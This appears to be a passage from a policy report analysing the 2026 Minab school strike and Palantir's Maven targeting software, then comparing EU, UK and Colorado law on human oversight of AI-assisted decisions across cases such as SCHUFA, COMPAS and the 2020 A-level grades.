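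The missiles struck at about 10:45 am, when children were in class. Satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line of roughly 325 metres that included the school and other buildings in the compound. UN investigators nevertheless concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That finding rules out a missile that was aimed at the base next door and went astray.

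### The number of dead

The United States has not published a death toll. The first figure below comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and the second from Gulf News. *Do not forget Minab* (Tehran Times) gives the prosecutor's count, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the independent count, and *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the UN's count.

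| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Press report, 11 March | at least 175 | "scores" |
| Iranian state media | 168 | most |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | more than 150 | about 120 |

The later counts are lower and close together. The UN mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes. Of these deaths, 22 were in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The mission's figures for the school came from Iranian officials, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, so they do not independently confirm the prosecutor's total. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources within the regime had confirmed the toll (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on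 Iranian school*). The independent count has since removed much of that doubt.

### Whether the software was to blame

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts. They said analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and had missed public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. The compound had probably been on a target list that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had built over decades. The sources added that military AI mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets, and the base was neither. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

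Bloomberg's sources agreed that the intelligence was out of date but also said some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from.

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the first mostly explains how the error got into the database and the second why nobody caught it later. Bloomberg's account is the better evidence on why nobody caught the error, since it came six months later and from people who had worked on the inquiry. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources who may have had reasons to shift blame, and the Pentagon has not released its report or a record of what Maven displayed.

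Albergotti may well be right about what AI could have done. A program that compared images from 2015 and 2025 would probably have detected a new wall and a football pitch. By his account, reviewers could ask for such a comparison if something looked odd, and it is unclear whether anyone did. But a comparison made only on request cannot help with targets that reviewers feel sure about, so it needed to run automatically for every target on the list.

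Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* also mentions reports that service members bypassed warnings about faulty targeting to speed up the first strikes. If that is true of Minab, the fault was worse than misplaced trust, because someone had a reason to stop and went ahead anyway. The officials Bloomberg cited instead described missed opportunities and high confidence, and we can't settle the matter without the inquiry's report.

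### Trust in a check that Maven did not make

It was a mistake to expect Maven to catch old intelligence, even if the software worked as Palantir designed it. Combining 150 sources does not correct an error in one of them unless another source contradicts it and the software compares the two. The analyst's note from 2019 did contradict the database, but it was in a separate system. Several feeds can also repeat one mistake. If a map, a target folder and a summary all take their label from the same database, a planner may mistake them for three independent confirmations.

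Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If Maven flagged 80% of outdated records and never flagged a good one, 984 records would have no flag, and four of those would be wrong. A planner who saw no flag could reasonably put the risk that a record was outdated at about 0.4%. If Maven did not look for outdated records at all, no record would be flagged and the risk would be 2%. An unflagged record looks the same to the planner in both cases, so a planner who wrongly believed that Maven checked for outdated records would underestimate the risk about fivefold and have less reason to open a recent photograph.

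This is an error of omission, but it differs from the radiology case. A radiologist's software checks for tumours, so the absence of a mark is some evidence that there is no tumour. If Palantir's description of Maven's role is correct, Maven was not checking the age of its data, so the absence of a warning was no evidence that the data was current.

Better training might have helped, but only if it covered what Maven did not check as well as how to use it. A warning that AI makes mistakes would not have been enough, because a planner could have distrusted all of Maven's rankings and still assumed that the label on the building was current.

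### Staff who used to look for civilians

After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian harm mitigation teams at the Pentagon. The teams mapped where civilians lived and worked, estimated how many might be near a target and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

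The cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. According to Truthout's summary of reporting by The Intercept, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine and may not investigate the Minab strike. No one from a civilian-harm team reviewed the school before the attack. Such reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine. Officials cited by Bloomberg attributed the omission partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of the planning.

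They also said it was unclear whether a review would have saved the school. If a first look at each target took an hour, 1,000 targets would have taken ten people 12.5 eight-hour days and one person 125. Even the old team might not have finished between the order and the attack. But the base had been on file for years, so a team working through the list in peacetime would have had enough time. That team would also have been mapping the civilians around the base, which is the kind of information the database lacked, whereas a targeteer assesses whether a building is worth hitting.

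The haste of late February is therefore a poor excuse for the whole failure. It explains why the last reviewers had little time, but the wrong entry had remained in place for nearly seven years after an analyst noticed the changes.

### Palantir's answer

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users of tools such as Maven often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

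The first half of Palantir's defence is reasonable. A contractor cannot inspect every building in a secret database, and the Pentagon chose to keep the analyst's note and the target list in separate systems. The second half is weaker as a moral defence, whatever its force in contract law. Palantir employs former senior military officials, including some with high-level security clearances who work at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. Those at Centcom had a good chance of learning what users thought Maven did. Nobody has shown that they knew users expected it to catch old intelligence, but if they did, Palantir should have corrected the users or built the check.

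The Pentagon had the same opportunity and more authority, and could have told its planners in one sentence that Maven did not verify how old a target's classification was. Under Thompson's standard for foreseeable mistakes, it needed to foresee only that a list compiled over decades would contain buildings that had changed use, not an error about this particular school.

### The unreleased inquiry

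Some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources, but public answers came much more slowly. On 9 March, President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, without offering evidence. That month, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth "when we have it".

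Democrats in Congress also asked questions in March. Forty-six senators demanded an explanation of the strike, and more than 120 members signed a letter asking how far the military had used AI in Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a war crime. Their party was in the minority in both chambers, so they could not issue subpoenas.

In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, promised Congress transparency. According to Shalev, he conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by early July, more than 120 days after the attack, the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor released any findings. CNN found that the military had also delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school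 strike*. On 14 July Trump told Fox News that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The officials cited by Bloomberg said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

The Pentagon has still not published it. The military has some reason to keep details of its targeting secret during an active war, but admitting that it hit the school, and saying whether a person or a program was supposed to check the age of the record, would not tell Iran anything useful. The delay also matters in practice because other commands use Maven, and allied forces that work with them have no official account of what went wrong.

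### The UN mission's finding

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, is the only official body to have published a judgment. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd. It held that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, because US forces had struck while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This is a finding of recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but it is harder to fit to the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge.

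The finding is difficult to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. If every reviewer was confident that the school was a military building, it is hard to name one who was aware of a substantial risk. The American military as a whole did have the information, in the analyst's note, and it knew that its target list was old. That may be enough to hold the state responsible. A criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of the risk. The strongest candidates are probably the senior officials who ordered 1,000 strikes in a day after cutting the staff who looked for civilians.

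The mission and Bloomberg's sources also disagree about what the planners believed. The mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials Bloomberg cited described an old classification that nobody had updated. Both accounts could be true, but they would call for different remedies, because a better database would not have verified a recent tip about the commander.

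The mission had limited evidence on such questions. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that it had no access to Iran and that its findings captured only part of what had happened, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. It could use images and wreckage to establish what the missiles hit, but it largely had to infer what American planners knew.

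The White House dismissed the report, and a spokesperson said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had withdrawn from the Council. Centcom denies striking Lamerd. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), although prosecutors elsewhere could use its evidence.

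### A directive for weapons

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

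Maven recommends a target, people approve it, and a separate missile flies to the coordinates they chose. Because Maven is not itself a weapon, the directive doesn't limit how old its data may be or how often its recommendations may be wrong, and it sets no minimum time for reviewing one. The law of armed conflict still requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it leaves those details to each military.

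Extending the directive to Maven without changing its wording might achieve little. Cooper has said that humans kept the final say over what to attack and when. On the available evidence that was true at Minab, where people took part at every stage of the kill chain, but they lacked independent information about the building. The FDA's test for medical software would be more useful, because it depends on whether the professional can review the basis for a recommendation. A military version could require Maven to show when someone last confirmed each target's use, and from what source. A planner who saw "last confirmed 2016" next to a building would have had a reason to check it again.

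### What changed afterwards

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it, including inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some Centcom staff had thought they already had this check. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had caught some anomalies.

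The software should help, but it is hard to judge how much from the number of anomalies it has caught without knowing how many it has missed. It can compare a record only with sources it can reach, so it would still miss a note in a disconnected system. Staff may also trust an unflagged target more than they did before, and they would have better reason to. To know how much more trust is justified, they would need a test in which someone plants outdated records in the list and counts how many the software finds.

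The Pentagon has made Maven a permanent programme and is using it to do some of the work once done by staff the department has cut. According to Truthout, service members now assess the civilian environment with Maven and another AI system, AskSage. Turse (2026) adds in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

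Software could do parts of this job well, such as searching Iranian websites for schools near every target. The danger is that the same system may propose a target and then assess the risk to civilians from the same data. If Maven had done both in February with the Minab record unchanged, its risk assessment could easily have repeated the error in its target proposal. A separate team is valuable largely because it starts with different sources.

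### Whether Maven makes strikes safer

Supporters of military AI argue that one terrible error should not decide whether armies use it. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which sometimes cause horrific accidents but have fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison depends on figures that nobody has published for Maven. It also leaves out the number of strikes, as Albergotti partly acknowledges. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but lets an army carry out four times as many, the number of such errors doubles.

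Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate, but the rise in deaths does not show that Maven caused them. The Pentagon counted nearly 500 civilians killed by its operations in 2017, one in 2023, two in 2024 and 153 in 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). All the deaths it confirmed for 2025 came from three airstrikes in Yemen. Such totals depend mostly on the number and size of military campaigns, so a fair comparison would need the rate of civilian deaths in similar strikes planned with and without Maven.

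Shabibi also describes an earlier strike in which a correct detection by Maven contributed to a wrong decision. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The detection did not show who was in the vehicle. Three farm workers were inside, on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and later opened a second review, whose results it never released.

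## Laws that reach the advice as well as the decision

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover Maven, because people approve the targets it recommends. Civilian law has a similar gap. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" has long worried lawyers, because an organisation might escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produced.

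Ofqual made a version of this argument in 2020, when the GDPR still applied in England. It said its A-level model made no automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part. Teachers did supply estimated grades and rankings, but except in the smallest classes, they had no control over how many pupils would get each grade.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores, which use the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.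 The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, a company that calculates a credit score makes an automated decision itself if the lender "draws strongly" on that score, even when a bank employee signs the refusal. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it significantly affects the person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software did this automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

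The judges also worried about who would explain the refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Similarly, the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis did not know how Loomis's COMPAS score had been calculated.

Under the ruling, the GDPR prohibits such a score unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human step in. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

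### Applying the ruling to a risk score or a grade

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. The same score could be a decision at one institution and advice at another, so someone has to find out how often people depart from it.

This has an advantage over the approach in *Loomis*, where the main evidence was the judge's own statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. A pattern across many cases does not depend on anyone's memory. But relying on the pattern can exaggerate the score's influence. Suppose banks refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores and would have refused 90 of them anyway. The score changed seven decisions, but a court that looked only at the pattern would attribute all 97 refusals to it.

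In Dane County, commissioners departed from about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. A European court would probably not find that a score with this record played a determining role, although it changed about one decision in 18. (The comparison is only an analogy, because the EU has a separate directive, with a similar rule, for personal data in criminal justice.)

The 2020 A-level grades are much closer to a credit score. University offers depended on them, and a university that rejected an applicant for missing a required grade could not explain how the model had produced the grade the applicant received. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, calculating the grade was itself a decision, whatever the university did afterwards.

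### Meaningful involvement and material influence

The UK has left the EU, so it does not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Applying this test requires considering, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Approving every recommendation without opening the file would probably not count as meaningful involvement, but reading each file and still agreeing every time might.

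The Act also lets organisations make most automated decisions without consent or a specific law, provided that they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

Colorado's 2026 law covers decisions that a system "materially influenced", so it can apply even if a person seriously considered the case. None of these laws governs bail hearings in Wisconsin, but a good way to compare their tests is to apply them to the Dane County hearing that the commissioner called "a close call" before following the risk score.

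| Test | Would it cover the commissioner's decision? |
|---|---|
| EU: the decision-maker draws strongly on the score | Probably not, if commissioners often depart from the scores |
| UK: no meaningful human involvement | No, because the commissioner heard both sides |
| Colorado: the system materially influenced the decision | Probably yes, if the score tipped the balance |

Colorado's test fits background advice best, because it can cover close decisions like this one. It is also the hardest to apply to a single case, because nobody can observe what the commissioner would have done without the score.

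### What an explanation must contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing that finding then asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

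According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. One suitable method is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Defendants can work this out for themselves from the Public Safety Assessment's published points table, but Loomis could not do so with COMPAS.

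A company also cannot withhold information simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Under a similar rule, the Wisconsin justices could have obtained the information about COMPAS that they tried to get from the lawyers.

Such an explanation can reveal a wrong input, but it reveals little about whether the score predicts well. A customer might learn that moving house lowered her score, but not whether people who move house are less likely to pay.

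### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that apply before any harm occurs. Its strictest duties concern two groups of high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including education, credit and justice. *High risk AI systems*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives software for preparing judicial decisions as an example of a high-risk system.

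The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly if the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

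The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a deployer, such as a hospital, court or school. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them it is being used.

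Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision can also ask the deployer for an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a human makes the decision. The research programme AlgoSoc notes that the right applies only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

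The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A school knows whether a teacher read an essay before confirming the engine's mark, though it may not know how the engine weighted the essay's grammar. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. To challenge a mark, a pupil would need to know what part the teacher played.

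Article 86 of the AI Act and the duty to tell people about AI assistance apply only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The list includes emergency triage software, but a program that reads scans or monitors ward patients for sepsis usually counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. A pupil can therefore have a right under the Act to learn how software affected a grade, while a patient has no equivalent right for a diagnosis.

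### What the AI Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The Act therefore requires the developer of an essay-scoring engine, but not the developer of a purely military targeting system, to help users resist automation bias.

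Some classroom software is also outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* classes software that proposes marks for tests as high-risk if the marks count towards a final grade. But it excludes programs that check homework for plagiarism, because they do not monitor students during a test. AI detectors examine the same kind of unsupervised work, so they would probably be excluded too, even though a false accusation can harm a student more than a slightly low mark.

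Annex III also exempts systems that do not significantly affect the outcome of a decision, for instance because they only do preparatory work. Developers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify and must document their reasons. Systems that profile people never qualify, according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

One of the Commission's examples of an exempt system is hard to defend. In it, the human supervisor of an online exam suspects a student, and software then analyses the student's typing and reports behaviour consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving a completed human activity. But the supervisor has not yet made a decision, and the report could easily turn the suspicion into a formal accusation. The accusation against Orion Newby at Adelphi University rested on both an impression of his essay and a detector score, and it would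 be strange to call the score a minor addition. Analysing a student's behaviour for signs of dishonesty also looks much like profiling.

### The postponed timetable

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for Annex III systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for Annex I products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

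Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A developer can keep selling new copies of an old model if its design stays the same. Hospitals therefore don't have to replace working software immediately, but developers have a reason to leave a weak model unchanged, since a substantial improvement would bring it under the new rules.

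It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act became generally applicable in August 2026, and Article 86 is not in the part that was postponed. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a pupil who asked for an explanation today might not get one.

The 2026 regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they must now only help staff develop that understanding and need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains, but it does not apply yet.

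### Compensation

The AI Act does not provide for compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients who blame a hospital or doctor still depend on national malpractice law.

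The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not need to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

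Proving this about software would often be impossible without the developer's own files. Once a victim has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
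- The victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that what they are trying to prove is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A pupil who lost a university place because of a wrong grade would normally get no compensation under it.

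A manufacturer might also argue that a wrong score is bad information and not a defective product. In 2021 the CJEU held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed a health column with advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Under the new directive's preamble, too, information is not a product. The argument seems weak for a medical program whose only function is to calculate a score, but courts have not yet had a chance to rule on it under the new directive.

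### A missed case of sepsis

Suppose that in 2029 a patient on a hospital ward in the EU develops sepsis. A program first sold in late 2028 gives her a low risk score, so no alert appears. This reassures the nurse, treatment starts six hours late, and the patient loses a foot.

Under the AI Act, the hospital should have monitored the program and trained the people overseeing it. It must report the incident if the incident counts as serious. The patient can complain to a regulator, but she has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the program is a medical device outside Annex III. If she consults a lawyer a year later, the logs may be gone unless another law required the hospital to keep them. The SCHUFA ruling probably would not help her, since doctors treat many patients for sepsis without an alert and so do not draw strongly on the absence of one.

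The Product Liability Directive gives her a better chance. Her medical record and the low score make a claim against the developer plausible, so a court orders it to disclose its test results. If the developer had advertised a sensitivity of 80% but its own tests found 50% in hospitals like hers, that would be strong evidence of a defect. The court would presume a defect if the developer withheld the results, or if she showed that it had broken a requirement of the AI Act meant to prevent such injuries, which could include the duty to design for human oversight. The developer could still argue that she would have lost the foot even with prompt treatment.

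The outcome could be different if the developer had told the hospital truthfully that the program misses 40 of every 100 cases, and had warned staff not to treat the lack of an alert as an all-clear. The patient might then be one of the 40 expected misses, injured by a product that worked as described. Her better claim would be against the hospital for letting nurses rely on the program, but she would have to prove that claim under malpractice law, without the help the abandoned directive might have given her.

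Colorado's law divides fault between developer and deployer. In a case like this one, this rule would let a court weigh the developer's misleading accuracy figure against the hospital's failure to check it. The court would find it hard to decide how much each contributed, especially if nobody can explain why the program gave that patient a low score.

### Whether oversight duties ask too much

Critics object that laws like the AI Act rely on vigilance that people do not have. The doctors in the Lahore trial had learned to evaluate a chatbot's output critically, yet planted errors still lowered their scores. Being aware of automation bias does not prevent it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

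A duty that people cannot fulfil may also make their legal position worse. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys an accurate diagnostic program and reduces its doctors to checking the output. Because checking takes less time than diagnosing, the clinic gives each doctor more patients, until the doctors can do little but accept what the program recommends. The law requires a human overseer, so the doctor becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs blame that belongs partly to the clinic and the developer.

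The AI Act places these duties on organisations. The developer must make oversight possible, and the clinic must give the people overseeing the system authority and support. A clinic that left doctors a few seconds for each case would struggle to show that it had done this, and a doctor's failure to notice an error could then count as evidence against the clinic.

How well this works depends on what regulators accept as support. The Act sets no minimum time for a review and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. For remote biometric identification, however, it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement and border control where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

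Regulators could make the general duty more specific by requiring a test like the Lahore trial. A hospital would give its reviewers, under their usual workload, past cases that include known errors in the software's advice. It would then count how many errors they caught and how much good advice they rejected. If the reviewers did badly, the hospital would have to give them more time, change the software or stop using it, because another reminder about automation bias would probably achieve little.

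## What the cases share and where they differ

A law that requires human oversight assumes that the overseer will notice when the software is wrong. The table shows who noticed in nine cases and what followed. It leaves out the radiology and chatbot experiments because the researchers planted most of the errors in them.

| Case | Who signed the decision | Who could see the advice | Who noticed the error | How long that took | Who could contest it | Who bore the consequences |
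|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis score | Nurse or doctor | Hospital staff | University researchers | About three years from release | A patient who sued | Patients and bedside staff |
| COMPAS score in *Loomis* | Judge | Judge and both sides, without the formula | Nobody proved one | Never settled | The defendant, on appeal | Loomis, whose sentence stood |
| Two US court orders, 2025 | Judge | An intern and a law clerk | Lawyers in the cases | Three weeks and three days | The parties | The judges, through publicity |
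| A-level grades, 2020 | No individual | Ofqual and exam boards | Pupils, on results day | Four days to a reversal | Pupils, by protest | Pupils and two senior officials |
| Massachusetts essays, 2025 | No individual | Districts saw the scores | A teacher | Before the final results | School districts | The contractor, which had to fix the scores |
| AI accusation at Adelphi | Integrity officer | Professor, officer and student | The student | 14 months to a ruling | The student, in court | The student, then the university |
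| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Missile crew | Missile crew | Investigators | After the launch | Nobody in time | Two airmen, who died |
| Lavender, by officers' accounts | Commander | Analysts, but not always commanders | Army staff, in a sample | Two weeks into the war | Nobody on the list | People wrongly marked |
| Minab school, 2026 | US commanders | Planners and reviewers | An analyst, in 2019 | Years before the strike | Nobody before the strike | The dead and their families |

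None of these cases contains evidence that the person who signed found the error first. But the table is a biased sample, so it can show how review fails but not how often. When a reviewer catches a mistake, as Adam Hart did in Henderson, usually nothing happens and nobody writes about it.

### How errors get past a reviewer

Many of the people who signed had no independent information to check the advice against. Loomis's judge could not see how COMPAS had weighed his record, and the reviewers at Minab relied on the same database entry. The effort required to check advice also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced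 over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem unaided.

Information alone is not enough, however. The radiologists who accepted wrong grades for mammograms had the images in front of them.

Catalonia's prisons may be an example of both problems. Officials there use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the program 3.2% of the time, and that 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first covers all ratings and the second only the high ones. If most prisoners get a low rating and most low ratings are right, officials should usually agree. But the program does not show officials this 18% figure, so they have no reason to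 treat a high rating more sceptically than a low one.

Lack of time explains the Patriot crew's mistake better than it explains the mistakes in the other cases. It also gives advice more influence in less extreme settings. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people under time pressure moved their final judgments closer to the AI's. Yet doctors in the first Lahore trial of planted errors had about 12 minutes for each case and still missed many of the errors, and the record at Minab was wrong for years. More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check the advice against a source that could contradict it.

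In some cases, people trusted a check that nobody had made. Staff at Centcom expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and lawyers cited the first CorMedix opinion because a federal judge had issued it. In the Patriot case, the computer had classified the aircraft, as the crew believed, but the classification was wrong. Telling users what a system doesn't check would have helped the staff at Centcom but not the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who needed better classification rules or a second source.

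The developer and the user may also each leave the same task to the other. Palantir said checking the intelligence was not its job, while some of the Pentagon's planners thought the software checked it. Epic's customers bought a sepsis model that had not been independently tested, and many never tested it themselves. In Massachusetts, by contrast, the contractor investigated and had the essays rescored. The state could identify the faulty scores, and anyone could reread an essay to see whether the complaint was justified. A disagreement over who should have tested a medical model is much harder to settle after the patients have been discharged.

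Advice does not always sway the person who gets it. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of doctors who had not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessment wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would have resisted wrong advice, because a doctor who adopts a correct assessment may write the same note as one who reached it alone.

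### Why some errors come to light sooner

The A-level grades lasted four days because every pupil got a result on the same morning and many could compare it with what their teachers expected. Doctors get no such signal from a wrong sepsis score, because a patient's condition may worsen for many reasons. With bail, nobody can learn whether a detained person would have come to court, so mistaken detentions can't be discovered.

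Mistakes are also more likely to be caught when somebody gains from finding them. CorMedix's lawyer had reason to look because the client had just lost. A hospital patient has no one reading the chart on their behalf until there is a lawsuit. But an opponent looks only for errors worth finding. Texas school districts, for example, had little reason to contest scores that could not affect their ratings.

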